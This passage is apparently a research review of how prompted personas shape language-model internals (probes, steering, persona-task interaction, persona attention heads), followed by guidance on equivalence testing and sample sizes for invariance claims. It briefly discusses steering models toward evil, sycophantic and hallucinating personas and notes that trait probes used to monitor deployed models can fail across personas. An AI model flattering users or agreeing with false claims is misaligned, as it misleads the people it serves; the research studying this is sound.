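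Steering with the same kind of probe in Qwen-3.5-122B did not have a comparable effect on choices. The probe also predicts weakly in the hardest case, the evil persona, where its scores correlated at 0.24 with the persona's preferences and so accounted for about 6% of their variance. The Assistant's own preferences were a worse predictor, correlating at −0.15 with the evil persona's. The shared direction seems to be real in Gemma, but it explains only part of how each persona ranks tasks.

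### Facts with the wording held constant

Personas can also differ in what they would accept as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as 15 historical figures and types, then scored fixed statements with a probe that separates true statements from false ones. One statement for Darwin was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, which is false but was widely believed in his time. They compared such statements with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

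Each of the 15 persona prompts lowered the scores of claims the character rejects more than the scores of claims the character believes. The persona therefore affected how the model represented identical sentences, and the effect depended on the character's beliefs. The statements were in the user's turn, where the assistant's persona may have little influence, but putting them in the assistant's turn gave similar results.

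The effect was too small to count as a change in worldview. Even training the model on a character's answers raised the score of claims that character believes by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When the researchers wrote such a claim into the trained model's reply and then objected that many experts disagree, the model stood by the claim 14% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly changes what the model says. Their probe may also track how likely a sentence is to appear, which the prompt could change too.

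### Crossing persona with task

The studies so far change one direction at a time. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, instead asks how the effect of a persona combines with the effect of a task, such as writing a haiku. The design uses four prompts. *XY* has both the persona and the task. *XB* has the persona with a baseline task, giving advice on a difficult decision. *BY* has the task with a baseline persona, "a thoughtful person", and *BB* has both baselines. With *h* as the activation at one layer and token, the terms are

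$$\Delta_X = h_{XB}-h_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{BY}-h_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_{XY}=h_{XY}-h_{BB}$$

$$\text{Inter} = \Delta_{XY}-\Delta_X-\Delta_Y$$

Δ_X is the persona term, Δ_Y the task term and Inter the interaction. If the persona and task effects add up, the interaction is zero. Suppose the values along some direction are 1 for *BB*, 3 for *XB*, 4 for *BY* and 7 for *XY*. The persona term is 2, the task term is 3 and the combined effect is 6, so the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 = 1.

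Xu then tests whether the interaction affects the output. While the model processes *XY*, Xu replaces its activation with the additive prediction, *h_BB* + Δ_X + Δ_Y, which would be 6 instead of 7 in the example. Xu measures the effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the replacement, over the next ten tokens. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

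At the last token of the prompt in Gemma 2 2B, the median divergence grew with depth, from 0.0004 at layer 6 to 0.033 at layer 10, 0.37 at layer 14 and 1.37 at layer 18. These figures come from four personas, including Karl Marx and Yoda, on three tasks. At the first two tokens of the answer, the divergence stayed low until later layers. Xu used the same answer text in every condition there, so differences in answer text don't affect the comparison at those tokens. The patterns were similar in two small Qwen models and with a larger set of eight personas and six tasks.

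The activations themselves are less additive. At layer 14, the combined effect and the sum of the two terms had a median cosine similarity of 0.87 at the last prompt token, so about 24% of the combined effect's squared length lies outside the direction of the sum. The persona term also confounds the speaker with description length, because "a thoughtful person" is much shorter than the longer persona descriptions, which run to about 20 or 30 words.

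To check whether the persona persists after the replacement, Xu had Gemma write 80 tokens for eight personas on three review tasks and looked for words typical of each persona, such as "scalability" and "redundancy" for the engineer. One condition subtracted the persona term at the last prompt token, which would leave 5 of the 7 in the example.

| Condition | Outputs with at least one persona marker | Different markers per output |
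|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 16 of 24 | 1.21 |
| Additive prediction at one site | 14 of 24 | 0.92 |
| Persona term subtracted at one site | 15 of 24 | 0.96 |
| Persona text removed from the prompt | 1 of 24 | 0.08 |

Subtracting the persona term made almost no difference, but removing the persona text removed nearly all the markers. This weakens the case for additivity. A small change in output is good evidence for the additive prediction only if a wrong vector in the same place would have changed the output much more, and here a vector with the persona subtracted did as well as the additive one. Measuring the divergence after the subtraction would show whether the shorter test can distinguish the two vectors.

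The markers are also words, so the test measures the persona's vocabulary. The teacher's list includes "for example" and "understand", which could appear in anyone's review. With 24 outputs per condition, the differences among 14, 15 and 16 mean little, but the difference between 15 and 1 is hard to attribute to chance.

### One position does not describe the network

The persona persists after the subtraction because every answer token can still attend to the persona text, such as "a senior software engineer", at every layer.

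Xu also tried the reverse, putting the persona into a prompt that lacked it. The prompt began "As a thoughtful person", and Xu replaced the activation at its last token with the one from the full persona prompt. The median divergence from the persona's own output fell only from 3.05 to 2.64, closing about 13% of the gap. Using the additive prediction instead closed about 7%, and repeating this at up to nine layers did no better.

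A model can have identical features at one token under two persona prompts and still give very different answers. For example, its features under a pirate prompt and an economist prompt could match at the last prompt token and diverge ten words later, when an attention head attends to the word "pirate" in the prompt. Conversely, a large difference at one token may have little influence on the answer because the rest of the network gets the same information elsewhere. Anyone claiming that a feature is shared by two personas, or specific to one, should name the layers and tokens where this holds.

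Adding a persona direction throughout the answer covers more of the network, but may still not replace the prompt. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting in Llama 3.1 8B, using a judge model that rated answers from 0 to 100:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Character types, including pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
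| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply knowledge, such as a biography or a pirate's vocabulary. A prompt supplies that knowledge as text the model can use at every word. But coherence also fell from about 88 with prompting to 49 with steering, so some characters may have scored badly because the text was incoherent.

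Researchers could test how a persona prompt affects later tokens through attention by replacing the keys and values at the persona's tokens with those from another persona's prompt, a few layers at a time. The two prompts would need the same number of tokens. If replacing the keys and values in the middle layers made an economist persona choose as a pirate persona does, but didn't change its style, the network would be using different layers for choices and style.

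### The same trait under different personas

A direction found in one persona may not work in another. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness under several prompted personas. The direction for a given trait differed between personas. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and matched differences in how the directions steered the model and how well they worked as probes.

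What this shows about the model depends on the text used to compute the directions. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) distinguishes directions taken from a prompt alone, from a prompt with an answer, and from an answer alone. In a common method, the model writes answers under prompts that encourage or discourage a trait, and researchers take the difference between the average activations in the two conditions. Within the pirate persona, this subtraction cancels the effect of words he uses in both conditions, such as "ye", but not of words he uses only when he is assertive. If the assertive pirate writes "Belay that!" and the assertive economist writes "The evidence is unambiguous", their directions will differ even if the model represents assertiveness identically in both.

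Steering would not expose the problem, because the pirate's direction would promote "Belay that!" and the economist's would not. A probe fitted to one persona's vocabulary would also do worse on the other's. The cause of these differences matters for the claim that personas change the representation of the trait itself, but it hardly matters to someone monitoring a deployed model, since the probe fails either way.

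Fixed answers would separate these explanations. Let *x*⁺ be an assertive answer and *x*⁻ an unassertive one, both written by a third party, and let the model process each under both personas. The difference between the two trait directions is then

$$v_P-v_E=\big[a(P,x^+)-a(P,x^-)\big]-\big[a(E,x^+)-a(E,x^-)\big]$$

The interaction from the crossed design cancels the effects of words that change the activations equally under both prompts. Comparing the two personas' directions requires a noise floor, because two samples of questions from a single persona would also give slightly different directions. Cosine similarity alone may be a poor measure, since *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found that it can miss persona differences that a linear readout recovers. Testing each direction as a probe under the other persona, with the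 text fixed, would be more informative.

The preference results in Gemma are consistent with a direction that changes between personas. If the pirate's and the economist's directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, either can steer both personas to some extent, but each works best on its own persona. Gilg and colleagues found something similar, in that their probes were biased towards the persona they came from.

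### Three heads for persona and style

*Steering at the Source* traces persona control to three attention heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B and three in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The study covers six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist "Loser" character. For each trait, it takes the difference between answers that the model wrote under target and neutral prompts. It scores head *i* by

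$$s_i = \big\langle f(o_i)W_i,\; f(\mathrm{MHA})\big\rangle$$

where *o_i* is the head's output, *W_i* maps it into the residual stream, MHA is the output of all the heads in the layer together, and *f* takes the difference between target and neutral averages. The scores of all the heads add up to the squared length of the layer's total difference, so each is the head's share of it. The same three heads scored highly for every trait.

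Steering these heads strengthened the traits and usually damaged coherence less than steering the residual stream. In Qwen, setting the high-scoring heads in a few layers to zero sharply lowered the trait ratings, while removing random heads did not. MMLU scores barely changed. Unlike Xu's subtraction, this intervention covered every token of the prompt and the answer, so the same heads could not reintroduce the information at later tokens.

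The model may use a single mechanism for speaker and style, or the experiments may not have separated the two. The scores come from answers that differ in wording, so a head that carries only style can score highly. The judge rates how strongly an answer expresses a trait, and might rate a malicious plan lower if it is written in neutral prose than if it uses cruel language. Stable MMLU scores show that the heads are not needed for factual knowledge, but not whether they affect a persona's choices.

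Some results suggest that the heads carry more than style, since steering them strengthened sycophancy and hallucination, which concern what the model asserts. But in Llama, steering the heads was not the most effective way to strengthen the three harmful traits. With coherence kept at 80 or above, it gave an average hallucination rating of 38.5, compared with 56.3 for steering the residual stream after the attention block. The paper infers that harmful responses are more than a matter of style and involve other circuits, which fits two partly separate mechanisms better than one.

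Separating style from choices would take one intervention that changes only style and another that changes only choices. For sycophancy, researchers could remove the three heads and have the model answer "yes" or "no" when a user asks it to confirm a false claim. If the model still said yes but no longer flattered the user in longer answers, the heads would carry the flattering style but not the agreement. If both disappeared, style and agreement could still have separate mechanisms, because each head writes 128 numbers per token and could carry the two in different directions. The next step would be to remove one direction at a time from the heads' output.

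Model size may also affect the answer. In Gemma-3-12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same study found such heads spread over several layers. Small models may combine functions that larger ones separate. Gilg and colleagues raise a similar possibility about the preference direction that Gemma's personas share.

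## How much data a claim of invariance needs

A feature that belongs to the network rather than to one persona should stay the same when the persona changes. Finding no difference is weak evidence of this, because researchers with too little data would usually miss a real difference. Suppose a model processes the same 20 continuations under a pirate prompt and an economist prompt, and a feature averages 0.3 higher under the pirate prompt. If the differences for single continuations have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about −0.17 to 0.77. The interval includes 0, so the difference is not statistically significant, but it also includes differences more than twice as large as the one observed.

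Researchers often read a nonsignificant result as "no effect". Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found that phrase in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a nonsignificant test. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory, performs as well as the original. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent. In their test of persona lines, Rauba and colleagues take a nonsignificant result to mean only that the test detected no shift in their similarity scores. The eight personas without a significant effect in long inputs may therefore still have had an effect.

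### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test can support the claim that a difference is smaller than a margin *m*, which the researcher fixes before seeing the data, though no sample can show that the difference is exactly zero. An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis of no difference, so researchers can mistake a failure to detect a difference in a small or noisy sample for evidence of sameness. An equivalence test avoids this by starting from the hypothesis that the difference is at least *m*, which makes sameness harder to establish with such a sample.

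The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. For paired runs, it works like this:

1. Choose the margin *m*.
2. For each of *n* continuations, subtract the feature's average under the economist prompt from its average under the pirate prompt.
3. Compute the mean *d̄* and the standard deviation *s* of these differences.
4. Compute one statistic for each end of the range from −*m* to *m*:

$$t_L=\frac{\bar d+m}{s/\sqrt n},\qquad t_U=\frac{\bar d-m}{s/\sqrt n}$$

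5. Claim equivalence only if *t_L* is above the critical value and *t_U* is below minus the critical value. For an error rate of 5% and a large sample, the critical value is about 1.65.

Suppose *m* is 0.2, *s* is 1 and *d̄* is 0.05. With 100 continuations, *t_L* is 2.5 and *t_U* is −1.5, so the second test fails. With 400 continuations and the same mean, the statistics are 5 and −3, and both tests succeed.

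A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer as the two tests. The researcher claims equivalence if the whole interval lies between −*m* and *m*. In the example, it runs from −0.12 to 0.22 with 100 continuations and from −0.03 to 0.13 with 400. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

A difference can be significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) tested 12 models on logic puzzles in English and Korean and found significant differences between the two languages for four of them. None exceeded 4.8 percentage points, and the study's margin was 10. The effect of negative adjectives in Poonia and Jain's study, about a quarter of a percentage point, could well be a similar case. If the difference is neither significant nor within the margin, as with the 100 continuations, the result is inconclusive.

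Measures of dissimilarity, such as one minus the Jaccard overlap, require only one of the two tests. High similarity between two personas is never evidence against invariance, so the researcher only has to show that their dissimilarity exceeds the noise floor by less than *m*.

In a Bayesian analysis, the researcher updates a prior distribution for the difference with the data, then finds the interval that holds 95% of the resulting probability. If that interval lies entirely within the region of practical equivalence, from −*m* to *m*, the researcher accepts equivalence. If it lies entirely outside, the researcher concludes that the difference is large enough to matter. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a flat prior and a large sample, this interval is nearly the same as a 95% confidence interval, so the rule is a little stricter than the two tests.

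*Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* also describes the Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds of one hypothesis against another. A Bayes factor of 6 in favour of no difference turns even odds into 6 to 1. The factor depends on how large a difference the other hypothesis predicts. If that hypothesis mostly predicts huge differences, data from a small but real difference can count as evidence for no difference.

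### Choosing the margin

A claim of invariance depends on the equivalence margin as well as the data. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model designs by their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten at 0.03. A researcher who sets the margin after seeing the results can therefore often get the conclusion they want.

One option is to base the margin on the noise floor, measured by rewording a single persona's prompt. If rewordings typically change a feature's average by 0.3, a margin of 0.3 supports the claim that changing the speaker matters no more than changing the wording. But an unreliable measure has a high noise floor and so gets a wide margin. It is safer to also check that the margin is smaller than effects known to be real. *Making two action heads agree* (2026), a study of robot control, set its margin at 2%. In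 controls where the true effect was zero by construction, the measured effects reached at most 1.44% after allowing for sampling error, while the weakest effect the study treated as real was 5.93%. In persona studies, the noise floor may overlap with real persona effects, and then no margin separates the two.

The margin can also be a fraction of a known difference. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points to compare models within a group, because that group differed from the next by 30 to 48 points. *Learned but Not Read* (2026) set its margins at 20% of an improvement measured earlier, but that measurement came from the same test set as the equivalence test, and the paper calls the margins exploratory. For personas, the margin might be a tenth of the difference between the default Assistant and an evil character, measured on questions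 that the equivalence test doesn't use.

A third option is to set the margin at the smallest change that affects the output. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a similar example from pain research. On a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, the smallest important difference is 9 millimetres, because that is where patients start to say they feel slightly better. For a feature, a researcher could steer with increasing strength until the model's choices begin to change. If raising the feature by 0.5 shifts the probability of answer A by one percentage point, and smaller shifts don't matter for the research question, the margin is 0.5. This is the most meaningful of the three margins, but it takes another experiment, and the margin may vary with the layer, the token and the question.

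When none of these is available, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough data to detect. For two separate groups of 100, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. This threshold depends on how much data the researcher could collect, so it does not show that smaller differences are unimportant.

### How many pairs a test needs

If the true difference is zero, the number of pairs needed is approximately

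$$n=(z_{0.05}+z_{0.10})^2\left(\frac{s}{m}\right)^2=(1.645+1.282)^2\left(\frac{s}{m}\right)^2\approx 8.6\left(\frac{s}{m}\right)^2$$

The first number in brackets comes from the 5% error rate. The second comes from the power, the chance that the test succeeds when the claim is true. A power of 80% allows a failure rate of 20%, which is split into 10% on each side because the observed mean can miss on either side of zero.

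Singh's formula replaces 1.282 with 0.84, the value for a miss on one side only. This lowers the multiplier to 6.2 and gives 60% power at a true difference of zero, instead of the intended 80%.

If the true difference isn't zero, the study needs more data, because the estimate has less room before it reaches the margin. This table gives the number of pairs for 80% power, with the margin in units of *s*:

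| Margin | True difference is zero | True difference is half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 54 | 155 |
| 0.2 | 214 | 618 |
| 0.1 | 856 | 2,473 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs needed. The formula can also be used to find the margin that a given number of pairs can test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) had a judge compare two independent sets of answers to 220 prompts. Both sets came from the same system, so the true average difference was zero even if the judge was biased. The differences for single prompts had a standard deviation of 0.94. With that spread, 220 prompts give 80% power for a margin of about 0.19 on the judge's scale.

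The *s* in the formula is the standard deviation of the paired differences, which can be much smaller than that of the scores themselves. If scores under the two prompts have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation *r*, then

$$s=\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

When the same continuation runs under both prompts, *r* is often high because the text is the same. With *r* = 0.9, *s* is 0.45σ, and a margin of 0.2σ needs only about 43 pairs. With different texts for each persona, the same margin needs 429 texts per persona. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set its margin in this way, at 3 points on a 100-point scale. That is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters.

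Researchers who want to compare paired results have to save a record of which results belong together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 questions in each of two conditions but no record of the pairs, so it had to base its claim of equivalence on the averages of three runs.

For a feature that is either active or inactive, *s* depends on how often its state differs between the two runs. If the feature is equally common under both personas but changes on 20% of the texts, *s* is √0.2, or about 0.45. Showing that its frequencies under the two personas differ by less than 5 percentage points then takes about 685 texts.

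Frequencies can stay equal while many individual results change in opposite directions. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics questions. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points, but on 17.7% of the questions one was right and the other wrong. By Singh's formula, a margin of 2 points would take 2,730 questions, or about 3,780 with the larger multiplier. Similarly, a feature can have the same average under two personas without responding in the same way to each text. Claiming that it responds in the same way is stronger and needs its own test, such as comparing how often the feature changes with the noise floor.

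### Tokens from one text are not independent

A study of activations can easily collect thousands of values, but values from the same text tend to be alike. If a feature is stronger under the pirate prompt on one token of a letter, it is probably stronger on the next token too. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this as the share of the total variance that lies between texts and not within them. For *n* values in groups of *B*, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the correction from survey research, which leads to an effective sample size of

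$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(B-1)\rho}$$

With 100 texts of 50 tokens each and ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 15.7, so the 5,000 tokens are equivalent to about 320 independent ones. A confidence interval that ignored the grouping would be about a quarter of its proper width. Lengthening each text to 500 tokens would give 50,000 tokens but raise the effective number only to about 330, if ρ stayed the same. Getting the same total from 1,000 texts of 50 tokens would raise it to almost 3,200.

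For paired runs, ρ should describe the differences in activations between the two prompts, not the activations themselves. Much of the variation between texts is common to both runs and cancels in the subtraction. The differences can still be strongly correlated within a text, since a persona may have a large effect throughout one text and none in another.

Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), models gave 2,400 answers to 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. One of Nadaf's test sets had 5,200 answers from only eight distinct prompts.

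Grouping test items by prompt also weakened one of Nadaf's claims of equivalence. In a test of whether an edit to the model's weights acted selectively, the effect's 95% interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, within the margin of ±0.4. The calculation used 195 versions of 75 prompts. If the versions of a prompt added no independent information, the interval would be about 1.6 times as wide and extend to about −0.48, outside the margin. Nadaf therefore keeps only the weaker conclusion that the test found no difference.

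The simplest remedy is to average within each text and run the test on the averages, with the number of texts as *n*. If several texts answer the same question, or several questions are paraphrases of one another, the averages should be over those larger groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes an alternative, clustered standard errors, which keep every value but widen the interval according to how similar the values in a group are. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) took the first approach to compare simple and complex probes of model internals, averaging over training runs within each of ten models and using the ten models as its sample.

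### Personas are a sample too

Even thousands of texts cannot make up for a small number of personas. If a feature stays the same between a pirate and an economist, it might still change for a child or a robot. Suppose a researcher draws *k* personas at random from a large collection and finds no exception to the claim. If a share *p* of the collection were exceptions, the chance of drawing none would be (1 − *p*)^*k*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the data still allow at 95% confidence:

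$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/k}$$

If eight personas show no exceptions, up to 31% of all personas could still be exceptions, at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit below 5% takes 59 personas without an exception, and lowering it below 1% takes 299. Kaur (2026) also calculates 299 for harmful outputs in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Medical researchers use similar limits for side effects that did not occur in a trial. A common shortcut puts the limit at 3/*k* for *k* personas, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples above 30, and for eight personas it gives 37.5% instead of 31%. The exact formula also works at other confidence levels, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this flexibility for small samples. At 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the formula, and the limit for eight personas rises to 44%.

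Persona studies rarely have enough characters to support a strong general claim. Gilg and colleagues could steer Gemma's choices under all six personas they tested, but up to 39% of personas could still be exceptions. With the 15 characters Sturgeon and colleagues used, that limit is 18%. Even these limits assume random samples, and researchers usually pick personas because they are vivid or easy to describe. Drawing them at random from a fixed list, such as the 275 roles of Lu and colleagues, would at least support a claim about that list.

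The formula also assumes that the study would detect every exception. If it detects only 80% of them, the limit for eight personas rises from 31% to 39%.

A claim about the average persona needs less data than a claim about nearly all personas, but the number of personas still limits its precision. Suppose a feature's difference from the default Assistant varies between personas with a standard deviation of 0.4. With eight personas, the 90% interval for the average difference extends at least 0.27 to either side, however many questions each persona answers. The study therefore could not show that the average difference lies within 0.2 of zero.

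Reusing personas across experiments does not enlarge the sample of personas. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) tested 75 personas in 20 combinations of method and model, and used a joint test because treating the 20 results as independent would have overstated the evidence. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a model answered up to 116 survey questions under each of 2,700 short biographies. When the study accounted for both repeated questions and repeated biographies, large effects such as that of ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

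### Testing many features

A whole set of features counts as invariant only if every feature in it passes. If each has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, ten features all pass only 11% of the time, and 100 features practically never do. Each test needs much higher power to give an 80% chance that all of them pass. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, the number of pairs needed rises from 214 for one feature to about 390 for ten and 550 for 100. Real features are often correlated, which usually reduces the problem somewhat.

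This kind of joint claim doesn't need a stricter error rate for each test. If even one feature truly differs by the margin or more, that feature passes its test at most 5% of the time, so the whole set passes at most 5% of the time.

Testing many features and reporting only those that pass can produce false claims of invariance. If 1,000 features all differ by exactly the margin, about 50 will pass by chance, and all 50 will be wrongly reported as invariant. The Holm procedure, which *NOLLI* used for its 12 models, limits the chance of even one false claim to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a test fails. With 1,000 features, the first threshold is 0.00005, and a single feature needs about 670 pairs for an 80% chance of meeting it.

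Choosing features and testing them on the same texts also makes some features look invariant when they aren't. Suppose 1,000 features all differ by 0.3 between the pirate and the economist, and the standard error of each estimate is 0.1. The 20 with the smallest observed differences will average about 0.06, because chance lowered their estimates the most. On new texts, their average would be 0.3 again. Similarly, features picked for their large differences look more specific to a persona than they are. Selecting features on one set of questions and testing them on another avoids both errors.

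### A difference the method must detect

A feature that is never active passes every equivalence test, because its difference is always zero. So does a probe at the wrong layer, or a judge that gives every answer the same score. A claim of invariance therefore needs a positive control, which is a known difference that the same method must detect. Kaur makes this point about safety tests that find nothing. Such a result is hard to weigh unless the tester has tried the procedure on a model known to have the problem and measured how often it finds the problem.

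Nadaf ran a check of this kind on the judge model that rated answers. Before the main experiments, Nadaf required the judge to find misaligned answers at least 15% of the time in a model already known to be misaligned, and it found them 24% of the time. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* included a design known to behave differently from the others. Its error differed from the best other design's by 0.033 (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041), so the measure could detect a difference about as large as the margin of 0.03.

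A method that detects the difference between a pirate prompt and an empty one may still miss a difference as small as the margin, so the size of the control matters. Researchers can plant a difference of known size by steering along the feature's direction in one condition. If the planted difference equals the margin, the test should indicate equivalence in at most 5% of repetitions. This checks the statistics and the feature dictionary, but not whether the researchers recorded the layer and tokens where personas have their effect. They can check that with a pair of personas already known to differ. For a test of preferences in Gemma-3-27B, for example, they could use the Assistant and the evil persona from the study by Gilg and colleagues.

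A control also has to work in the same setting as the claim. If a feature is hardly active in a certain kind of text, its difference between personas will be small there in any case. *Making two action heads agree* handles a similar problem by dividing each effect by the largest effect the system could show, and it treats the test as uninformative when that maximum is close to zero.

### Bounds on persona effects in practice

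Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) took many of these precautions in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, which studies models' answers, not their internals. They asked a model the same question twice, changing one attribute of the persona, such as its tolerance for risk. They measured the attribute's effect as the resulting change in the log-odds of answering A rather than B. The study covered 57 attributes, three kinds of question, and seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model and a version of it with further training.

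Zhou and colleagues mainly asked how training changes these effects. They call the factor by which training multiplies an effect its gain. If training doubles the effect of risk tolerance and halves that of gender, the gains are 2 and 0.5. They estimated gains from 181 questions and used them to predict effects on 45 new ones. They kept all versions of a question in the same set and computed confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, so the many personas that answered one question did not count as independent evidence.

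Zhou and colleagues then tested whether gains from one pair of models help to predict effects in another. They compared the borrowed gains with a single multiplier for all attributes, fitted to the second pair. When they adjusted both the level and the spread of the borrowed gains, none of the 42 transfers differed significantly from the single multiplier. They read the upper end of each interval as a bound on the benefit they could have missed, rather than treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that borrowed gains are useless. In 39 transfers, this bound was below 1 point, where a point is 1% of the squared size of the effects to be predicted. They had chosen 1 point in advance as a reference size, though not as a threshold for practical importance. These 39 results resemble one-sided equivalence tests with a margin of 1 point.

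Such a bound is more informative when the model's own gains improve prediction more. For OLMo-3, the model's own gains improved prediction by 3.1 points, while borrowed gains improved it by only 0.19 on average. For Llama 3.1, the model's own gains added only 0.07 points, so the failure of borrowed gains to help is weak evidence that the patterns differ.

The size of an effect also depended on the rest of the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues placed an attribute inside a full biography, its effect in the base models was 2% to 10% as large as in a short prompt. A margin suited to short prompts would make almost any two values of an attribute look equivalent in a biography.

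The study also has an example of false similarity. Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts, replaced their worked examples and estimated the gains again. The old and new gains had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the average gain left in, but 0.15 to 0.63 after the average was subtracted from each set.

An example with two attributes shows how this happens. Suppose the gains are 1.1 and 0.9 under the old wording and 0.9 and 1.1 under the new one. The uncentred correlation, which is the same as the cosine similarity, is

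$$\frac{1.1\times0.9+0.9\times1.1}{1.1^2+0.9^2}=\frac{1.98}{2.02}\approx0.98$$

The gains average 1 under both wordings, and this shared average dominates the calculation. Subtracting it leaves 0.1 and −0.1 under the old wording and −0.1 and 0.1 under the new one, so the pattern has reversed completely.

The hidden differences affected predictions. For the model Tülu, the old and new gains had an uncentred correlation of about 0.98. Yet the old gains, rescaled to fit the new prompts, predicted effects 1.39 points worse than a single multiplier did, while newly estimated gains predicted them 1.92 points better than the multiplier. Noise probably isn't the main reason for the low centred correlations, because Zhou and colleagues estimated that, with the original prompts, gains from independent sets of 181 questions would correlate at 0.80 to 0.92.

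An equivalence test that only required a raw similarity of at least 0.95 would have accepted all of these comparisons of old and new gains. The same can happen with activations, so the margin should apply to what remains after subtracting the average over many personas. Researchers should also measure how well this remainder agrees between two halves of the data from the same persona, because a noisy remainder would have low similarity between personas even if the persona made no difference.
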